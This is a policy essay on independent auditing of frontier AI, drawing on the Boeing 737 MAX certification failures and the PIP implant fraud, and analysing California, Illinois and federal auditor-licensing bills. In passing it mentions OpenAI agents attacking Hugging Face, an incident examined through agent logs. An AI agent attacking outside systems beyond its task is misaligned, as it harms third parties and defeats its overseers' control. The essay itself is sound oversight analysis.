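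Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers check them. An insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to hire a competent auditor and take bad findings seriously. Weil notes that fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL in 1894, when electricity was new and they were paying for burnt buildings. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money.

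This works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its insurer has $10 billion to pay claims. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The insurer can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm. That gives it far too little reason to pay for a careful audit of catastrophic risks. Weil accepts this, and wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, while public authorities monitor the most extreme risks.

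Assignment by a public body is closest to the Gujarat experiment. The body would keep a list of qualified auditors and choose one for each developer, perhaps at random. Stein and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes and found that the right division of work between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry and the kind of audit, so an approach that worked for factories may not work for AI.

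Weil makes a related objection to relying on licences to keep private verifiers honest. If a government has enough expertise to police them well, it has much less reason to use them. The objection is partly right, because someone must decide who belongs on the list. But choosing among qualified auditors takes much less expertise and far fewer staff than doing the audits.

A combination of these proposals looks better than any of them alone. A levy could fund a fixed fee, a public body could draw an auditor for a three-year term, and a second auditor could repeat part of the work. But the draw needs several competent auditors. If only three can do the job and two have recently advised the developer, only one is left.

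## How aviation and medical devices delegate certification

Even if a public body picks the auditors, it still has to decide how much of the checking to do itself. In aviation and medical devices, governments have long delegated most of the testing and inspection while remaining responsible for the approval system. The United States lets employees of aircraft manufacturers act for the regulator, and the European Union lets private certifiers approve medical devices. Each arrangement has failed badly at least once. Two crashes of a new Boeing airliner killed 346 people, and a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for most of a decade.

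### How the FAA approves an airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issues three kinds of certificate for an airliner. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the factory, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to fly.

For a type certificate, the manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which safety rules apply, and add special ones for any feature the usual rules don't cover. They then agree on how the manufacturer will show that it meets each rule, such as by calculation, laboratory test or flight. The manufacturer does this work, and an engineer acting for the FAA decides whether the evidence is good enough. A new version of an approved aircraft can get an amended certificate after a review that concentrates on what has changed. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017,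 as the twelfth new version of a design from 1967.

The engineers who act for the FAA in certifying an aircraft often work for its manufacturer. The FAA has relied on them for more than 50 years because its own staff is limited and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better. It used to appoint many of them itself. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorises a company to set up a unit of employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf. Around the time of the 737 MAX, about 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500 people.

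These employees represent the regulator while they check a design, but Boeing pays them and decides whom to promote, so they are not a third party.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without the pilots' command. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Less than five months later a similar fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight with 157 people aboard.

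Aviation engineers try to keep the chance of a catastrophic failure below about one in a billion per flight hour. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours (an invented figure). Software that relies on one sensor then has a one in 100,000 chance per hour of acting on a false reading. If the software acts only when two independent sensors agree, both must give false readings in the same hour, and the chance of that is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion.

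Boeing accepted a single sensor because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a malfunction and override it. Federal guidelines allow four seconds for this. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test, and the rules did not require it to.

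In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight testers knew of the change but its key certification engineers did not. In 2019 an international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

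The House committee blamed the crashes partly on excessive delegation. It documented four cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to represent the agency's interests. One of them had agreed in 2013 to play down the fact that MCAS was a new function, because Boeing feared that calling it new would bring more scrutiny and pilot training. Another raised concerns in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, the two main problems in the crashes, but only inside Boeing. In a company survey that year, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

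Other official reviewers viewed delegation more favorably. A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was basically sound and that the FAA should improve it, not replace it. The FAA also defended its record, saying that its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs" (quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*).

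The airline industry's long safety record supports that defence, and so does one of the House committee's findings. FAA managers overruled their own engineers' objections to Boeing designs, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787. Bringing all the work inside the FAA would not have fixed this. But in the case of MCAS, the people with the crucial information worked for Boeing and had no duty to pass it on, which is a fault in how the FAA delegated.

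Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. If so, the compliance check was accurate, but the aircraft was still dangerous.

### The 2020 reform and Boeing's authority today

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act kept delegation but changed its terms:

- The FAA must approve each new member of an aircraft manufacturer's ODA unit.
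- Members may speak to the FAA directly, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical systems.

The act also set up an expert panel to examine manufacturers' safety culture. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against engineers through pay and layoff decisions. This makes the engineers' right to call the regulator less useful.

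Boeing kept its ODA throughout, but under tighter limits. The FAA renewed it in 2022 for three years instead of the usual five, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), and for another three in May 2025. The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the latter because of production problems.

The FAA returned this last power to Boeing through a trial. From 29 September 2025, the two issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) announced that both had found similar production quality over eight months, and that Boeing regained the right to certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026. The FAA still inspects the factories.

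Alternating weeks is a clever way to test a delegate, because both sides check aircraft from the same production lines. The test would have been stronger if Boeing's workers had not known whose week it was. The trial also covered only the final check on each aircraft, which can't reveal a flaw in the approved design, so every MAX with the original MCAS could have passed.

There are also reasons to doubt the FAA's inspections of production. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the agency's oversight of Boeing in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective* (2024). Earlier that year, a panel had flown off a 737 MAX in mid-air, and the FAA had limited production of the aircraft to 38 a month. By summer 2026 the limit had risen to 47 (Funk, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, 2026).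 In September it emerged that Boeing had paid a $3.1 million penalty for production and safety violations on the 737 (Ryan, *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, 2026). The inspector general has since opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

### Private certifiers and the PIP fraud

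In the EU, the maker of a simple medical device, such as a plain bandage, can usually declare for itself that the device meets the legal requirements. The maker of a riskier one, such as a pacemaker, needs a certificate from a notified body, a private or public organization that a national regulator designates and supervises. The notified body audits the company's quality management and reviews a technical file on the device's materials, tests and clinical evidence. Once the company has the certificate, it can sell the device throughout the EU. The regulators don't normally review each device themselves. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, which creates the usual conflict of interest. The EU's AI Act gives notified bodies a similar role for some high-risk AI systems.

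Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, was a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified PIP's quality management and reviewed a design file that described a medical-grade silicone gel. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with a much cheaper industrial gel.

TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, never examined PIP's business records and never had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from the inspectors. The purchase records would probably have exposed him, because PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

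After reports of unusually frequent ruptures, French regulators inspected the factory in March 2010 and stopped sales. By then more than 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. A British review found the implants at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of lasting harm to health. A court sent Mas to prison for fraud.

The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law at the time had not given notified bodies a general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to do more only if they had evidence that something was wrong. But a body that announces its visits and reads only the file it is given is unlikely to come across such evidence. (A Paris appeal court still held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.)

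In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the riskiest devices itself. It inspected PIP in 2000 and sent the company a warning about poor manufacturing. This counts somewhat in favour of public inspectors, but the FDA was inspecting PIP's saline implants, and it visited before most of the fraud happened.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 closed many of these gaps. In addition to yearly audits, notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product. A lead auditor generally can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Expert panels review the clinical evidence for some of the riskiest implants. Every notified body also had to apply again for designation, and teams that included experts from the European Commission and other member states examined the applicants.

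Surprise visits at the minimum rate would still miss many short frauds. A factory that cheats for two years has only about a 40% chance of a visit in that time. PIP cheated for roughly nine years, so it would almost certainly have had at least one visit.

### The shortage of notified bodies

Europe had around 80 notified bodies for medical devices in the early 2010s. When the new regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had qualified under it. Some weak certifiers had left the market, as legislators had hoped, but those that remained had more work on each device and thousands of older certificates to replace.

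By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission, which left about three-quarters of applications without a certificate. MedTech Europe, an industry association that wanted more time for its members, reported that a certificate took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before. Notified bodies complained that many applications were incomplete, so they weren't responsible for all of the delay.

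Many of the old certificates were due to expire in May 2024, which could have taken useful devices away from hospitals. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. The shortage kept devices with the older, weaker certificates on sale years longer than planned.

The number of notified bodies had recovered to about 50 by 2025. An AI developer would struggle to wait 13 to 18 months for a certificate, because it might replace the model before then.

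### Who should audit AI: public or private bodies

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues examine nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They found that public bodies tend to do more of the work when the possible harm is severe or uncertain, when checking a claim is expensive, when the auditor sees sensitive information, or when a few companies dominate the market. Private bodies do most of the checking for radio devices, which are numerous and relatively harmless.

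From this they derived three steps for deciding who should do an AI audit:

1. Ask how critical the audit is, given the possible harm, the uncertainty, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints should do it.
2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
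3. Choose the kind of auditor that best fits both answers.

To test whether a model could help design a nerve agent, Stein and colleagues would involve a public body directly, perhaps with outside experts it has appointed, because the possible harm is enormous, the auditor needs deep access to the model, and the results could help a criminal. They would have private firms, under public supervision, audit a developer's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only ordinary access.

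Brundage and colleagues would give private organisations more of this work, because they doubt that governments can hire enough specialists.

Stein and colleagues estimated how many they would need. They counted the public staff who audit each industry in the United States, divided by the industry's revenue and multiplied by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. For aviation, about 1,820 staff and $63 billion of revenue give 29 staff per billion, or roughly 720 for AI. Their published ranges allow for uncertainty:

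| Industry | Public staff | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They concluded that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of public auditors if AI remains risky and concentrated in a few companies. They call the figures rough, and the method has odd results. If revenue rose to $100 billion, the aviation ratio would give about 2,900 staff, even if the same few developers released the same number of models.

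The accounting figure is misleadingly low because it includes only two people at the SEC and leaves out the roughly 817 at the PCAOB, which inspects the audit firms. Adding the PCAOB staff would raise the scaled figure from under 30 to about 140. A government that leaves all auditing to private firms therefore still needs a sizeable inspectorate to watch them.

Their separate estimate of the work in each audit avoids the revenue problem. They expect each of four demanding kinds of test on a new model, such as an attack on the safeguards by weapons experts, to occupy 10 to 100 people for a month, so all four would take 40 to 400 person-months. Testing ten models a year would then need about 33 to 330 full-time staff, which again suggests that at least dozens would be needed and hundreds are plausible.

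The comparison describes how industries divide the work but doesn't measure which division makes products safer. It also rates public involvement in aviation as high at every stage of an audit. That is formally correct, but Boeing's employees made many of the findings on the 737 MAX for the FAA, so a rating based on who formally judges the evidence can miss who examined it.

### How far these lessons apply to AI

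An airliner's design stays much the same for years. Engineers know how its metal cracks and its sensors fail, and they have decades of accident reports to learn from. Medical devices are more varied, but each implant from a factory should match the one in the technical file. Frontier models mostly lack these advantages, and nobody has a list of their parts with a failure rate for each. The same trick may also defeat two safeguards on a model. No one can credibly calculate a one-in-a-billion risk for a frontier model the way an engineer can for a pair of independent sensors.

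Yet the MAX crashed because of its newest part, the MCAS software, while most of the aircraft was familiar. Delegation failed on MCAS, whose danger depended on how people would react to it. A frontier model resembles MCAS more than the rest of the aircraft, so a government has good reason to delegate less at first. Stein and colleagues observe that in aviation, healthcare and several other fields, public bodies first learned from their access to companies, then wrote more standard guidelines, and private auditors later took over some of the work. For AI, a public institute could keep the least settled tests, such as those for hidden abilities, and hand each test to private auditors once different teams reliably get the same result.

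Delegating certification could work better for AI than it did at Boeing. The FAA and Boeing had to check different aircraft in different weeks, but two teams can test identical copies of an AI model. A government could give the same model to a private auditor and its own testers, keep each team from seeing the other's results until both had finished, and delegate only if the auditor found nearly everything the government's team did. Planting a flaw in the model would make the trial harder to pass by luck.

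The 2020 law's protections for Boeing's engineers also suit AI, since they don't depend on a stable design. An AI developer's own safety researchers will usually know that a safeguard has failed before any auditor does. A duty to report such results to the regulator, with a penalty for managers who interfere, would have covered the kind of warning that stayed inside Boeing in 2016. Regulators would learn less if the company stopped running tests that might give bad results, so an auditor also needs to check which tests the company chose not to run.

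The PIP case shows why an auditor should examine what customers receive. An AI auditor could buy ordinary accounts without telling the developer, send the public service a sample of test questions and compare the answers with those of the version it audited. These checks are cheaper than a surprise factory visit and could happen every week. For internal models, the auditor would need unannounced access to the company's records and computers.

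Europe's shortage is the easiest of these failures to repeat, because there are far fewer AI auditors than there were notified bodies. If a law required 40 audits a year and auditors could complete only 15, the backlog would reach 25 after one year and 50 after two. The government would then have to block releases, let models out unaudited or accept superficial audits. It could avoid this by starting with the few most capable models and adding others only as fast as competent auditors become available.

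## Licensing AI auditors in the United States

American lawmakers have mostly chosen to rely on government-approved private auditors. Many of their laws and bills resemble the model that *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was also working with OpenAI.

### Regulatory markets

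Clark and Hadfield argued that governments struggle to regulate AI because private companies have most of the money and talent. In 2017 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation's budget was about $6 billion. They wanted some of this private investment to go into inventing better ways to regulate.

In this model, the government sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve and licenses private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits. Every developer has to hire one. The regulators choose their own methods and compete for developers' business. This differs from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, decides what counts as safe enough.

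Clark and Hadfield apply the idea to commercial drones, whose AI an attacker might fool with misleading images. The government might require that such attacks succeed on no more than 1 in 100,000 flights. One private regulator could make drone companies add a second sensor, and another could attack the drones itself every week to find their weaknesses. The regulator that met the target most cheaply would win customers, and the government wouldn't have to know beforehand which method was better.

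Competition between private regulators could become a race to the bottom. Developers would prefer the regulator that demands the least, and the others might lower their demands to keep their customers. The government can stop this if it can see the results. For example, a private regulator that oversees drones making 2 million flights a year should have at most about 20 successful attacks, so one with 200 should lose its licence.

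Catastrophes from frontier AI are too rare for the government to judge regulators by whether one happens. A lenient regulator that let the yearly chance of a catastrophe reach 1% would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. The government would have to inspect the regulators' work instead, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audits of public companies.

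Clark and Hadfield acknowledged that private regulation can fail, citing the credit-rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX. They found private certification of medical devices more encouraging, but the PIP breast implant fraud makes that view harder to accept.

### California's voluntary system

Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The two laws California adopted in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, are more cautious than an audit mandate.

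Under SB 813, California designates private bodies as IVOs and has until January 2028 to set the criteria they must meet. No developer has to hire one, so the approved auditors have no guaranteed customers. In Clark and Hadfield's model, the market works because developers must hire a private regulator. Without that requirement, a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to be audited.

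A voluntary start lets the state practise choosing IVOs before any company's release depends on the state's choices. But it probably won't attract much investment, because a firm that wants to hire 20 specialists needs some idea of who will pay them in 2028.

Earlier versions of SB 813 were more ambitious. In 2025, the bill offered developers some protection in lawsuits if an approved body had certified their model. By June 2026, its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, wanted a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Industry and university experts would have served on it with public officials and written voluntary safety standards for a range of industries, according to his office's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. Both the legal protection and the commission seem to have been removed before the governor signed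 the bill.

Losing the commission matters more for audit quality. Under the regulatory-markets idea, the government decides what is safe enough and private bodies work out how to check it. If a state mainly decides who may do the checking, it leaves more of the decision about what is safe enough to the IVOs, and developers can choose the IVO whose standard suits them.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of AI auditors. A register is weaker than a licence, because the public can use it to see who does audits but not necessarily whether they do them well. It can still help, for example by making it easier to notice when an auditor's clients keep having serious accidents.

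The 2025 version of AB 1405 also limited when an enrolled auditor could reveal a client's information. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists several exceptions, including court orders, consultation with another enrolled auditor and quality checks by professional bodies. Auditors could also answer an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator, but under that exception, an auditor who found something alarming would have had to wait for the regulator to ask. A duty to report serious dangers would be safer, because a regulator can't ask about a problem it doesn't know about.

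### The ASSURE Act

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed a much stronger bill, AB 1, on 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session. Her office's *ASSURE Act* (2026) describes the bill as an addition to SB 53, the 2025 law that makes developers publish their safety frameworks. AB 1 would require frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks before they use a model internally as well as before they release it.

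Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development would also have to accept "state-assigned embedded evaluators". These independent evaluators would work inside the company, much as American bank regulators keep examiners at the largest banks. Because the state would assign them, a developer couldn't choose a lenient one. They could also watch the company make a decision, while an auditor who visits once a year has to reconstruct it from records. The main danger is that they grow too friendly with the people they see every day. Much will depend on who employs and pays them and how long each one stays.

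The bill also responds to the summer's incidents. According to Bauer-Kahan's office, it is unclear whether the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was serious enough for SB 53 to require a report. AB 1 would cover such cases and give developers 24 hours to report them, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. (It would also let the state issue emergency orders.)

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing between reducing risks, research and serving customers, and to have the figures independently verified. Verifying them well would be hard, because auditors still lack computing records that a company can't falsify. Auditors might be able to compare the figures with electricity bills and chip purchases, but these show how much computing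 a company has more clearly than what it uses the computing for.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor of both bills. They are only proposals, and legislators may change them as much as they changed SB 813.

### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois's SB 315 already requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which creates immediate demand for auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the new auditors, who would investigate a developer's safety practices and whether it obeys the law, to financial accounting firms. The comparison helps explain the auditors' role, but it makes their methods sound more established than they are, since accountants have had more than a century to agree on theirs.

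Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of licensing. That is reasonable for a state with few frontier developers, which can wait to see whether California finds competent IVOs and whether developers in Illinois can find any auditors.

California will approve auditors but won't require anyone to hire them. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors, though the field has few established firms. A federal law could combine California's approval of auditors with Illinois's requirement to hire them, and Congress has been considering roughly that.

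### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require audits twice a year at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

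Obernolte and Trahan then turned the parts about frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on 23 July in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The larger draft has never become a formal bill.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill sorts developers by size. Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Developers above the two higher thresholds also need outside checks. The bill counts revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and includes those of affiliated companies so that a developer can't avoid a threshold by splitting itself up.

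A developer has to exceed both the revenue threshold and the spending threshold to move up a tier, which has an odd effect:

| Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier | Compulsory outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $12 billion | Very large | Yearly compliance audit, and an IVO's assessment at least every six months |
| $4 billion | $12 billion | Large | Yearly compliance audit |
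| $20 million | $12 billion | Frontier developer only | None |

The last company could be the most dangerous of the three. A start-up that has raised billions from investors, sells almost nothing and spends all its money on building one very powerful model would need neither an audit nor an IVO. Covering every developer that exceeds the spending threshold, with no second threshold to meet, would fix this.

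The bill also lets the government raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let someone train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### The yearly audit and the IVO's licence

Whoever does the yearly compliance audit doesn't need a licence, only "demonstrated competence", including access to people who understand the safety of frontier models. The developer can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must describe any important departures from the framework, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

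IVOs, which would do the adequacy assessments, do need a licence. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan that covers:

- the tests and methods it will use, and how it will keep them up to date
- how it will recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them
- any subcontractors
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors

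The official could set up panels of experts to advise on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. Subcontracting should help small specialist groups take part, because a group that specializes only in biology could work under an independent verification organization (IVO) that takes responsibility for the whole assessment.

Before granting a licence, the official must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. This is difficult because only a handful of developers will be in the top tier, and an IVO that specialises in frontier AI may get most of its income from them. The bill leaves the details to the official, who could reasonably exclude firms that AI companies own or control but could hardly exclude every firm they pay.

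The official must also find that every part of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses reach an acceptable level of safety. An IVO cannot guarantee this. It can find flaws and recommend corrections, but it will miss some flaws and cannot make the developer fix the others. Read strictly, the clause could disqualify every applicant. The official would probably read it more loosely, but Congress could avoid the problem by having the official judge whether the plan is likely to detect serious failures.

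### What an assessment involves

A top-tier developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the assessment would cover models the company uses only internally. The bill therefore avoids a major weakness of tests on public products. If the IVO couldn't see something important, it would have to note that in its report.

The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This would reduce the pressure that METR felt when companies saw its drafts first. The developer could redact the public version, but the government would already have the original. The official could also order an extra assessment to see whether another team reaches the same result.

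The developer in the first row of the table, with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending, shows how slowly this would begin. Suppose Congress passed the same text and it became law on 1 March 2027, and the official licensed the first IVO nine months later:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2027 | Deadline for the official's rules on frameworks and IVO licences |
| 1 December 2027 | The official licenses the first IVO that has room for a client |
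| 1 March 2028 | Deadline for the developer to publish its framework and hire a compliance auditor |
| 1 December 2028 | Deadline for the developer to hire an IVO |
| 1 June 2029 | Latest date for the first assessment, if the six months run from hiring |

The first judgement on whether the company's safeguards were adequate might therefore come 27 months after the law passed. If the company missed the deadline to hire an IVO by 90 days, it could owe up to $1 million a day, for a total of up to $90 million. Its executives would notice a fine that large, which is 4.5% of the company's average yearly revenue.

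But the duty to hire an IVO doesn't start until a year after the official licenses one with enough capacity, and the bill sets no deadline for that. If nobody qualifies, or an unsympathetic official rejects every applicant, the duty never starts. Some delay is justified, because it would be unfair to fine developers for not hiring auditors who don't exist. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework for presenting a sequence of steps as a list of duties, without stating their prerequisites. The FRONTIER Act at least states that a licensed IVO must exist first. A fallback would make the bill safer, such as having a public institute do the assessments if no IVO had a licence after 18 months.

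The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs have licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others out and whether they are really independent. These reports would give Congress some warning of a shortage of IVOs. A shortage could easily occur, since no public or private institution has evaluated frontier models at scale, according to CFR.

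### Overriding state laws

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers related to disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office identifies the relevant state laws as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Unlike the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act draft, these limits on states would not expire.

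States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set conditions for their own purchases. As written, the bill also seems to let a state require audits for discrimination, because the ban on state audit laws covers only catastrophic risks. Its likely effect on the state measures varies:

| State measure | Likely effect of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Mostly survives, because developers don't have to hire an IVO |
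| California's AB 1405 | Probably survives as far as it regulates auditors and not developers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Loses its yearly audit of frontier developers |
| California's proposed ASSURE Act | Loses its embedded evaluators and incident reports |

The sponsors clearly intend to cover Illinois, but a company could argue that the state's existing law does not impose a "new" duty.

Supporters of a single federal law want to avoid separate rules in each state. Under separate rules, fifty audit teams would need access to a company's most sensitive secrets, and two states could demand incompatible safeguards. These are better arguments for a federal law than the cost of the audits. If an AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, fifty state audits would cost the example developer $50 million a year, or about 1% of its AI spending.

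Opponents can reply that states have acted while Congress hasn't, and the bill's timing strengthens their case. Its limits on state law would apply on enactment, but developers would have up to a year to hire their first compliance auditor and probably longer to hire an IVO. Developers in Illinois could therefore go from a compulsory yearly audit to none for many months. Congress could easily close this gap by leaving each state law in force until the federal check that replaces it begins.

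The bill would still let a state attorney general request the reports and sue developers that break the federal rules. This would help if the federal government lost interest in enforcing those rules, but a state couldn't raise a standard that it considered too low.

### Supporters, critics and the bill's chances

Obernolte says the bill will protect Americans from catastrophes and give developers clear rules. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and another sponsor, stresses that it leaves smaller developers largely alone (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The original sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats.

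OpenAI has endorsed the bill, which is some evidence that developers could tolerate the audits, because OpenAI would be subject to all of them. But OpenAI would also escape the state laws that the bill overrides, and a large company can afford compliance costs more easily than a rival that has just crossed a threshold. Its support is therefore little evidence that the audits would be strict enough.

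Others in the industry have complained about the auditing and the amount of data they would have to share. The complaint about data deserves more attention, because every outside team that can see a model's safeguards or internal records gives a thief another target, and attackers have already gone after METR. For the compliance audit, a developer could insist that auditors work at its offices and take no copies. For the IVO, the developer's security rules would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored". This wording stops a company from using security as an excuse to hide things, but it will also cause disputes. The official should probably settle the common ones in advance with a standard set of security rules.

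Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but objects that it lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill would require developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years. This would preserve what the IVO saw, but it wouldn't require a developer to record, for example, which test results its executives had read when they approved a release. An auditor who arrived five months later would have to rely on the executives' memories. METR's inquiry at OpenAI depended heavily on logs of what the agents had written and done, so a duty to keep such logs would be an easy improvement.

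The bill is very unlikely to pass in its current form in 2026. Two committees of the U.S. House of Representatives received it on 23 July, and House records listed no further action as of 9 September. A week later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one. They could fix the revenue threshold and the gap in state audits when they do.

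### Does the threat of losing a licence make auditors careful?

The bill lists several findings that would require the official to revoke an IVO's licence. Some are uncontroversial, such as that the IVO submitted a misleading plan, failed to follow the plan or lost its independence. Most importantly, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer's failure to make the correction was the cause.

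*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) offers theoretical support for a penalty of this kind. It uses a mathematical model of a regulatory market to compare two ways for a government to reward private regulators. One is a bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches. The other, which the paper calls a vigilant incentive, pays the regulator unless the government finds that it missed something it should have caught.

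In their model, AI companies see how much effort a regulator makes and then decide whether to behave safely. Suppose careful work costs a regulator 1 unit, careless work costs nothing and the government's reward is 2 units. If companies behave safely only under a careful regulator, the payoffs are:

| Reward | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each catch | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
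| Payment unless it misses something | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |

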